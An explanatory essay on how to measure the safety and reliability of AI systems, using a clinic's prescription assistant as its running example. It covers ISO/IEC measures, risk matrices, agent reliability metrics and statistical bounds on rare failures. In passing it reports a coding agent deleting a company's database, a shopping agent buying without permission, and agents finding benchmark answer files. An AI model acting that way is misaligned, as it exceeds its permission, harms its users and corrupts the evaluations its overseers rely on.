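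Analysts can sometimes estimate how many hazards are missing from their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, then catching a second batch and counting the marked ones. The clinic's second team found 10 of the 20 hazards on the first list, so it seems to find about half of what is there. It found 30 in all, which suggests a total of about 60. The two teams found 40 between them, so about 20 would still be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Obscure hazards are hard for everyone to find, so 60 is probably too low.

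A developer can also change the score by describing the same hazards differently. Suppose one of the 18 hazards that the assistant handles is "confusing drugs with similar names". If the developer replaced this entry with ten specific pairs of names, all of which the assistant handles, the score would rise from 18/20 (0.90) to 27/29 (about 0.93).

Each hazard also counts the same, so a clinic that received only the score of 0.90 could not tell whether the assistant ignores two minor causes of delay or two hazards that could kill a patient.

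In the draft, ISO/IEC acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and expects evaluators to repeat the measurements as it changes. Repeating them helps to find faults, but successive scores may then have different denominators, so a rise or fall may reflect a change in the specification rather than in the product.

### Multiplying ranks

The draft's other two safety measures are ratings of risk. An evaluator gives each risk one number for its impact and another for its likelihood. The maximum level of safety risk is the highest product of these two numbers across all scenarios. Evaluators can create their own scale or use the draft's, which runs from 1 (no safety risk) through slight, moderate, significant, dangerous and extreme to 7 (extreme harm is unavoidable). These descriptions suit impact much better than likelihood, but suppose the clinic uses seven levels for both.

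A fatal combination of drugs might have impact 6 and likelihood 1. A short delay might have impact 2 and likelihood 3. Both score 6, so the clinic would treat them as equally serious. But the levels are ordinal, so any other increasing numbers would do just as well:

| Labels for the seven levels | Fatal combination | Short delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 32 × 1 = 32 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
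| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 5 × 6 = 30 |

Depending on the labels, the fatal combination can tie with the delay, score four times as high or score less than a third as much, although nobody has changed their mind about either risk. The doubling labels are perhaps the most realistic, since each step in severity or frequency often multiplies the harm. If so, the clinic should have added the original ranks instead of multiplying them, which would have put the two risks in the right order (7 against 5).

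The draft's scale is also odd in rating "no safety risk" as 1 instead of 0. A harmless event that happens all the time has impact 1 and likelihood 7, so it scores 7 and outranks the fatal combination.

A note in the draft mentions computing the mean level of risk for each scenario. Averaging makes the problem worse, because a more thorough list of risks can make the product look safer. If a scenario contains one risk that scores 30, the mean is 30. If the evaluator adds four trivial risks that score 2 each, the mean drops to 7.6. As a remedy, the draft says evaluators can give the whole scenario the highest score if any risk falls in a "dangerous zone" they have specified.

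Many organisations put the same ratings in a risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. They can also give a smaller risk the higher priority. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

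This can happen even if everyone agrees on what the levels mean. Suppose likelihood level 1 covers fewer than 10 cases a year and level 2 covers 10 to 99, and the severity levels use the same ranges for days of illness per case. Mixing up two skin creams makes 11 patients a year ill for 11 days each, so it rates 2 on both scales and scores 4. Late inhalers make 90 patients a year ill for 9 days each, so they rate 2 for likelihood and 1 for severity and score 2. The creams get the higher score even though they cause 121 days of illness a year and the inhalers cause 810.

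People who use such scores can reply that the scores are only for triage. A team with 200 hazards and one week may do better with a crude ranking than with an arbitrary order. This defence is reasonable when one hazard is both more severe and more likely than another, because it will rank higher under any labels. The labels matter when one hazard is more severe and the other more likely, which is the case for 441 of the 1,176 possible pairs of different cells (37.5%) on two seven-point scales.

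In a clinic, the proportion is likely to be higher. Developers usually fix errors that are both frequent and deadly first, so the errors that remain tend to be either frequent and mild or rare and severe. Triage by score is least reliable for these hazards. A team could keep the method if it also examined every hazard that could kill someone, whatever its score. The defence also does not cover the draft, which presents the ratings as measures of a product's safety, not just as a way to decide what to examine first.

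### Measures for trust and for risk in use

Trustworthiness and freedom from risk are qualities in use, so ISO/IEC's current measures for them, or for their older equivalents, are in its 2016 standard, 25022. In *Implementation of ISO/IEC 25022*, a doctoral dissertation on applying the standard, Jaradat (2024) counted 36 measures, 24 for general use and 12 for special needs.

The standard classes its measures of trust under satisfaction, which ISO/IEC defines partly in terms of users' attitudes to the product, so they measure users' confidence whether or not it is deserved. Evaluators who follow the standard must define exactly how they carry out each measure, including any questionnaire they use. This rule is useful, but two clinics can still use different questionnaires and report both results as "trust".

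The 2016 standard also has measures for each of the older model's three kinds of risk, but a note limits their scope to risks that arise from "insufficient product quality". That excludes harm from a product that works well. For example, if the prescription assistant were so good that the clinic closed its telephone line, patients who cannot write messages would lose their service, though no fault in the product caused this.

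According to the standard, comparisons of quality in use are valid only if the measurements come from the same context of use, so a developer could not properly use one clinic's results to reassure another that works differently.

Jaradat reviews research by people who have tried to use these standards. In 2005, Al-Kilidar and colleagues reported an experiment in which they used an earlier ISO standard to assess software designs produced by 158 final-year students in Sydney. They found ambiguous definitions, measures that required information nobody had, and concepts that overlapped so much that the formulas counted some things more than once. The current standards replaced that one but use many of the same kinds of formula.

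Zhao and colleagues (2017) objected that the formulas in the 2016 standard are linear, so each success adds the same amount to the score. For the clinic, going from two unaddressed hazards to none may matter far more than going from twelve to ten. Gong and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a higher number is better for some measures and worse for others. The safety measures in the 2026 draft still have this problem, since a high fraction is good and a high risk rating is bad.

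People who apply the 2016 standard sometimes leave out the risk measures. Jaradat describes Robles and Torres's (2023) evaluation of a staff management system, which covered effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction but not freedom from risk. His own guide covers economic risk but has no section on health or the environment. Pradanita and Rochimah (2020) included freedom from risk in their study of digital wallets, where it had the weakest correlation with overall quality in use (0.730) and satisfaction had the strongest (0.939). Users were very satisfied despite the potential risks, so a clinic could not safely substitute a satisfaction score for a risk measure.

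*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposes measures for trustworthiness and for environmental and societal risk. They follow the measurement logic of the two 2016 standards and are not tied to one product or field. The review's definition of environmental and societal risk covers effects on "public safety, social cohesion, cultural norms, and ecological systems". General measures are widely applicable, but a general formula can't determine what counts as one unit of damage to social cohesion, so somebody still has to decide that.

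The review also describes a 2007 formula by Vinayagasundaram and Srivatsa, which measures the "self-descriptiveness" of an AI system by dividing the number of comment lines in its code by the number of executable statements. A self-descriptive system is supposed to make clear to its users what it is doing and what they can do next. But patients, for example, never see the comments in the prescription assistant's code, and the review points out that the formula does not reflect how users interact with the system at all.

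According to the review, a lack of reliable, detailed information about AI systems is likely to be one of the main difficulties in testing its measures. A clinic that bought its assistant from a developer would probably have the same difficulty, because the developer holds the test records.

### What the fractions are good for

ISO/IEC's draft sets no rating levels for its product measures and warns that their values depend on "the quality and extent of the testing process", including whether the test cases are adequate and cover exceptional conditions. It also lets anyone using the measures modify them, as long as they explain why. In one example, an evaluator calculating the proportion of faults a developer has resolved changes the denominator from faults found during development and operation to faults that users found during testing and operation. This flexibility is sensible for a single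 project, but two developers could report measures with the same name that count different things.

The fractions work best for comparing one product with itself over time, using a fixed list. If the assistant handles 14 of 20 hazards in January and 18 of the same 20 in June, it has improved against that list, and the clinic can see which four hazards account for the change. A clinic could also write its own list and require every developer that wants the contract to report against it, so that developers couldn't raise their fractions by choosing a short list.

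When somebody finds new hazards, the clinic can keep the old list and report the new one separately. The assistant would then have two scores, 18 out of 20 on the original hazards and 9 out of 20 on the new ones, which are more informative than the combined 0.675. The developer may well have designed the assistant with the original list in mind, so the high score partly reflects preparation for a known test. The developer was less prepared for the new hazards, so about 0.45 is a better estimate than 0.90 for hazards that nobody has found yet.

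## Measuring systems that behave differently from run to run

A clinic with a fixed list of 20 hazards must test whether its prescription assistant handles each one. For conventional software, one test per hazard is often enough, because a program that calculates the right dose from a record today will do so again tomorrow. An assistant that runs on a language model may catch a dangerous combination of drugs on Monday and miss the same one on Tuesday. A score of 18 out of 20 then depends partly on the day of the test, and whether the assistant handles a given hazard is no longer a yes-or-no question.

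ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) relaxes functional correctness for machine-learning methods because "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs". One wrong dose from an AI system may fall within that expected rate, whereas in a conventional program it would reveal a fault that somebody should fix. Evaluators of AI systems therefore have to find out how often errors occur, on which requests, and how bad they are.

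ISO/IEC also defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its correctness "under any circumstances". Evaluators can't test every circumstance, so they have to pick some and see what changes.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most probable word each time, but its answers may still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly. That order can depend on how many other people are using the server.

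The assistant may also succeed with only one of two requests that mean the same thing, such as one that gives the drug's full name and one that says "more of the small white ones pls". The environment can change too, for example when the clinic's database switches to a different date format or the pharmacy's system stops responding. Conventional software also fails in these situations, but it tends to fail every time, so one test finds the problem.

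The remaining sources take effect over time. New patients, new drugs or a flu outbreak can change the mix of requests and raise the error rate even though nobody has changed the assistant. The developer may also replace the language model, in which case last month's tests were run on a system that is no longer in use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that evidence "expires when the model, corpus, or tool chain changes", where the corpus is the collection of documents a system searches. They recommend recording every such change and retesting whatever it affects.

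Repeating a test 100 times in one afternoon averages out random variation from sampling, but it doesn't measure how results would change with different wording, next month's patients or the next system update.

### Twelve metrics and 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure several kinds of variation at once. They ran agents on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the scores don't cover later models. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

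Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether the agents had broken any rules. The ranges below are averaged across the two benchmarks and come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

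| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often each action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another | 0.58–0.78 |
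| Consistency | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average of (standard deviation ÷ mean) for cost, time and so on | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
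| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
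| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a broken rule | 0.39–0.88 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that it has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the two scales have different floors. The agent that got only 17% of tasks right still scored 0.69 for reliability. A third of that score comes from robustness, where every agent scored at least 0.84 and so had little room to improve. The individual metrics are more informative than the gap between the two trends.

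### Two assistants that are right 80% of the time

Suppose a clinic tries two assistants on ten kinds of request, many times each. Assistant A always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two. Assistant B succeeds 80% of the time on every kind.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of at least one success in five tries | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
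| Chance of five successes in a row | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The outcome formula measures how much the results of a task vary. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is one half. The formula divides the variance by 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². For A, p is always 1 or 0, so every kind of request scores 1. For B, p is 0.8, so the score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

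The chance of five successes in a row matters to a patient who renews the same prescription every month. With system B, that chance is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for every patient. With system A, it is 1 for 80% of requests and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.8.

High consistency is useful mainly to people who know where the failures are. A is easier to manage once the clinic knows which two kinds of request it fails on, because the clinic can send those to a doctor and trust A with the rest. Until somebody notices the pattern, A fails the same patients every time. B spreads its failures evenly, and if its errors were independent, the clinic could raise its accuracy to about 94% by running it five times on each request and taking the majority answer. A majority vote would not improve A's accuracy.

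Five runs are also too few to measure consistency well. About a third of the time, all five of B's runs will succeed, giving the task a perfect consistency score. On average, B would score about 0.49 with five runs instead of 0.36. The Princeton team says it wanted to describe the runs it observed, not estimate a wider population. A clinic would want the estimate because it cares about how the system will handle the next request.

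The team's earlier formula had a worse problem. It gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as an almost even split. *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but those figures came from the earlier formula and are out of date.

Rabanser and colleagues' metrics are only roughly independent of accuracy, although the team describes them as independent. An agent that is right 95% of the time can't score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, however its errors are distributed. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 because it kept failing the same tasks, while another with 71% accuracy scored 0.71. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

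Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. It might be harmless for a prescription assistant to check allergies and dose in a different order from day to day, but it would matter if the assistant sometimes sent the renewal before checking either. Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

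### Rewording, faults and changed formats

The robustness metrics are ratios, so if rewording the requests cut an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its score for wording would be 0.90. An agent that does badly from the start has little accuracy to lose, so it can still get an excellent score. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model succeeded on only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but scored 0.98 for robustness.

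Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats but less well with rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a casually typed request. This may be partly because the test hides most faults from the agent. Faults occur in 20% of tool calls, but in the team's pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls. A pharmacy system that goes down for an afternoon would be a much harder test. The team acknowledges that its changes to the environment cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

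The effect of rewording varied between benchmarks as well as between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but the same kind of rewording made several models much less accurate on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it often takes the same one even when it slightly misreads a request. A web agent that makes a similar mistake can start an entirely different search. The prescription assistant is probably like the airline agent when it looks up a dose, and like the web agent when it has to work out what a patient means.

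### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

A clinic could accept a fairly high error rate if the assistant flagged the doubtful requests. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If an assistant assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers to 100 requests and 90 are right, it is well calibrated on those requests. To measure calibration, evaluators group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

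Good calibration does not necessarily help the clinic. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of requests right and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which requests a doctor should see because it is the same for all of them. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. The best agent's discrimination score averaged 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with the highest confidence. Most agents did no better than chance, even on τ-bench.

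The team uses the Brier score to measure overall predictability because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The assistant that always reports 80% would score 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), or 0.84, which equals the best score in the experiment. The three most accurate agents, which were right 79% to 80% of the time, scored 0.80 or 0.81, so each would have done better by reporting its average success rate for every task. For now, a clinic should probably use rules such as "always refer blood thinners" to decide which requests to refer, before relying on an assistant's own confidence.

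Faulty benchmarks affect these results too. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. Calibration improved for most agents when the team removed the 24 flawed airline tasks. The team also found that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file in their working directory or in online copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both before the final tests.

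### Two very different agents with a safety score of 0.99

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose one assistant breaks a rule in 1% of requests, always with high severity, for example by deleting patients' records. Another breaks a rule in 4% of requests, always with low severity. Both score 0.99, since 1 − 0.01 × 1 and 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 are equal. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, but Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to a product of probability and severity.

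The weights are also arbitrary. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions define 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A leaked medical record would therefore usually count half as much as a deleted one, and many patients would disagree with that weighting.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because violations are rare and an average would hide them, as with an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a separate hard limit that allows no decline. Princeton adds that breaking a rule differs in kind from failing a task. Both reasons are good, but the safety score is itself an average, so the agent in their example would still score 0.99 on it.

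The counts by severity are more useful. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the dashboard, however, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less, so their violations averaged at least medium severity. With only 26 airline tasks, the experiment could not detect a violation that happens once in thousands of requests.

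### Separating hard questions from unsteady answers

A benchmark score also depends on which questions the benchmark contains. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

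Assistants A and B both score 80%, but repeated runs reduce the uncertainty only for B. If the clinic cares only about its ten kinds of request, one run of each shows exactly what A can do. If the ten are a random sample from hundreds of kinds, A's true accuracy could easily be 25 percentage points higher or lower (capped at 100%), and the clinic would need to test new kinds of request to narrow that range. For B, five runs of each kind reduce the uncertainty to about 11 points either way, and 50 runs of each reduce it to less than 4.

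Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version looks like this, where p is the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The evaluator treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates their spread. The evaluator can then split the variation in the results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A's results vary only between questions, while B's vary only between runs of the same question.

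Real models show the same contrast. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of questions, one on reading simple tables about penguins and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Models averaged about 83% on both sets. Those averages don't show that models were more consistent from run to run on each penguin question, or that their scores varied more from one penguin question to another.

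The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks. Their method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose between such models by score might be choosing based on which questions the benchmark's builders happened to write. The narrower margins depend on the method's assumptions, though NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them. "Similar questions" means questions similar to those in the benchmark, so if the benchmark contains no misspelt drug names, the analysis provides no evidence about how an assistant handles them.

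Related methods can find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) assumes that a benchmark measures one underlying ability and flags questions whose results don't fit that assumption. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it flagged for expert review were faulty. The method could also flag a sound question that needs a different skill. BenchMIRT, a project from the research institute Ai2, tries to separate several abilities, using results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions.

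### A failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not use this definition because they argue that nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an AI agent, what requests it will receive or what conditions it will work under. They present their metrics as a working substitute while the field develops better definitions.

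Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, are stricter. Their "reliability triangle" makes a claim about reliability valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers) and documented evidence. This may be too much to ask of an agent that can browse the whole web, but a clinic could do it for its prescription assistant:

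- **Failure:** the assistant renews the wrong drug or dose, misses a listed interaction, reveals a record to the wrong person, or leaves a request unanswered for more than a day.
- **Envelope:** adult patients of this clinic, messages in English, 200 listed medicines, and the current versions of the language model and the database.
- **Evidence:** results from repeated tests on past requests, then monthly checks of a random sample, with new tests after any change to the envelope.

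It can be hard to decide what counts as a success. Pan and colleagues count a referral to a person as a success when the system recognises that it lacks support for an answer. That seems right for a doubtful request, but if every referral counted as a success, an assistant that referred everything to a doctor would be rated perfectly reliable. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. A clinic might agree with this rule but find it hard to check because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a language model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

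Counts of incidents during use also need to be compared with the amount of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times, but Waymo's drove much further. Zoox's rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083. Likewise, a clinic that counted ten complaints about its assistant would need to know how many requests the assistant had handled.

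### How much of trustworthiness this covers

Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because in AI research it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Their rules against exposing personal data partly cover privacy, but they do not measure fairness, transparency or accountability. They also leave out deliberate attacks, and they point out that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. An assistant that reliably renewed as many prescriptions as possible would be an example. Pan and colleagues would add two dimensions: recoverability, or whether people can detect, stop and reverse failures, and governability, or whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions.

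The metrics cover an important part of trustworthiness, defined as the ability to meet expectations verifiably, because a patient who expects the right medicine expects it every month and however she phrases the request. They cannot show whether the clinic has chosen the right expectations. The results are also limited to two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and a language model judged safety. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

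There is also little evidence yet that the scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues discuss three incidents: a coding agent deleted a company's database, a shopping agent bought something without permission, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. They conclude that their metrics could have revealed each weakness before release, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards, when it was already clear what to look for. A better test would score many agents before release and check whether those with higher scores cause fewer failures per request in use. According to Pan and colleagues, researchers still lack the collection of field records this would require.

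## Testing and modelling rare, severe failures

If an error affects one request in 100,000, a clinic that handles 60,000 requests a year should expect it about every 20 months. If that error is a fatal overdose, the clinic needs to know about it before it happens, but a benchmark with a few dozen tasks will almost certainly miss it. Longer tests help, but they soon become impractical. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to get more information out of each test, and to estimate the chance of an accident from the steps that lead to it.

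### The 3/n bound

Suppose the prescription assistant fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles n requests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993) use this model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software that controls systems such as aircraft.

If p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 requests will come out clean about 37% of the time, so a clean result of that length is weak evidence. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would be only a 5% fluke:

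(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the clinic needs about 300,000 requests without a failure. If one request fails, it needs about 474,000 in total, because the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74 when the calculation uses a 5% chance of seeing at most one failure instead of none. The clinic should choose the length of the test in advance, because extending a test every time it goes badly gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

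If the clinic had no serious failures in its first year, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 60,000, or one in 20,000, which would mean three serious failures a year.

### How AI breaks the assumptions

The bound holds only if the requests are independent trials, the system stays the same throughout, and the test requests resemble real ones.

Suppose a developer writes 5,000 test requests and runs each one 60 times, for a total of 300,000 runs without a failure. If certain requests always fail and the rest never do, the repeats add no information. The developer then has only 5,000 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 100,000.

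The clinic would need five years to receive 300,000 real requests, and the developer will probably replace the language model several times before then. Strictly speaking, each replacement resets the count to zero. Repairs have the same effect in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time.

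The test requests also need to match the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the assistant is used in. Suppose one request in 1,000 depends on a handwritten hospital letter, and the assistant makes a dangerous error on one in 100 of those. That is one dangerous error per 100,000 requests, but a test set without handwritten letters would never reveal it, however large the set. The profile can also change in response to the assistant. Someone who wants opioid painkillers may keep rewording a request until it works, and last year's requests won't include tricks people have found since.

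### Failure-rate targets and the limits of testing

Safety engineers usually set targets per hour of operation. For civil airliners, Littlewood and Strigini cite a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, though this target excluded software faults. They note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this strict target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

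IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which is safety that depends on control systems working correctly. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) explains that the standard's approach is to quantify risk and reduce it until it is acceptable, and that it covers most fields except avionics and medical equipment. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives their limits for systems that operate continuously, and how much testing of a single copy the 3/n bound would require.

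| Target | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion hours | 340,000 years |
| A processor for urban trains | 1 in 1 trillion hours | 340 million years |

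At this clinic, one failure in 100,000 requests would mean 0.6 failures a year, or one about every 15,000 hours, which would not meet even SIL 1.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an awkward result of these figures. One part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

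Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, and those testing 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also considered testing a program, fixing each bug found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

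Common faults show up early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They conclude that better statistical models would not solve the problem, because the failures themselves contain too little information.

An agent that answers separate requests can be tested faster than flight-control software because many copies can run at once. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't test it much faster than an aircraft would use it. If the agent takes 20 seconds per request, 100 copies could get through 300,000 requests in 17 hours. But somebody would have to write 300,000 realistic requests and check the results. At a minute each, checking would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. If the checker noticed only half of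 the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would double to 6/n.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of these methods because there are decades of data on how safely people drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n bound the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

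Even a record of that length would leave gaps. Suppose a company's cars have driven 275 million miles without a human driver and have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. That distance is ample for comparing injury rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures. It is barely enough for comparing death rates, since even a record with no deaths would only show that the cars were probably no worse than the average human driver. If the company gathered those miles by carrying the public, people would also have accepted the risk before the evidence was available.

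Now suppose several of these cars drive into a closed construction site on a freeway, and nobody is hurt. The injury rate would not rise, because it counts only harm that has already happened. But driving into a construction site is dangerous even when no worker is in the way.

Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a fleet's miles may contain far fewer independent trials than they appear to. If the cars had covered most of their 275 million miles on city streets, the total would be little evidence of how they handle freeway closures.

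Analysts can check whether events are independent. Pan and colleagues did this with their monthly counts of how often test cars in California left autonomous mode. If events occur independently at a steady underlying rate, the variance of the counts should roughly equal their mean. This was nearly true for Cruise and Zoox, but the variance was about twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Without a correction, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

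### Using what people already know

The 3/n bound doesn't account for what people knew before the test. For example, a clinic might know that an earlier version of its assistant worked well for years. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence. An evaluator starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing beforehand. If a system has run for a time t without failure, this observer's probability that it will survive a further time s is:

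t ÷ (t + s)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%, and the chance of five more is one in six.

A favourable prior can have the same effect as extra testing. Suppose the earlier version of the assistant handled 240,000 requests without a serious failure. If the clinic counts them in full, 60,000 failure-free requests with the new version bring the total to 300,000 and the limit to 1 in 100,000. But a sceptic who thinks the new language model is quite different might count each old request as a tenth of a new one. The total would then be 84,000 and the limit 1 in 28,000. The statistics can't determine which weighting is right.

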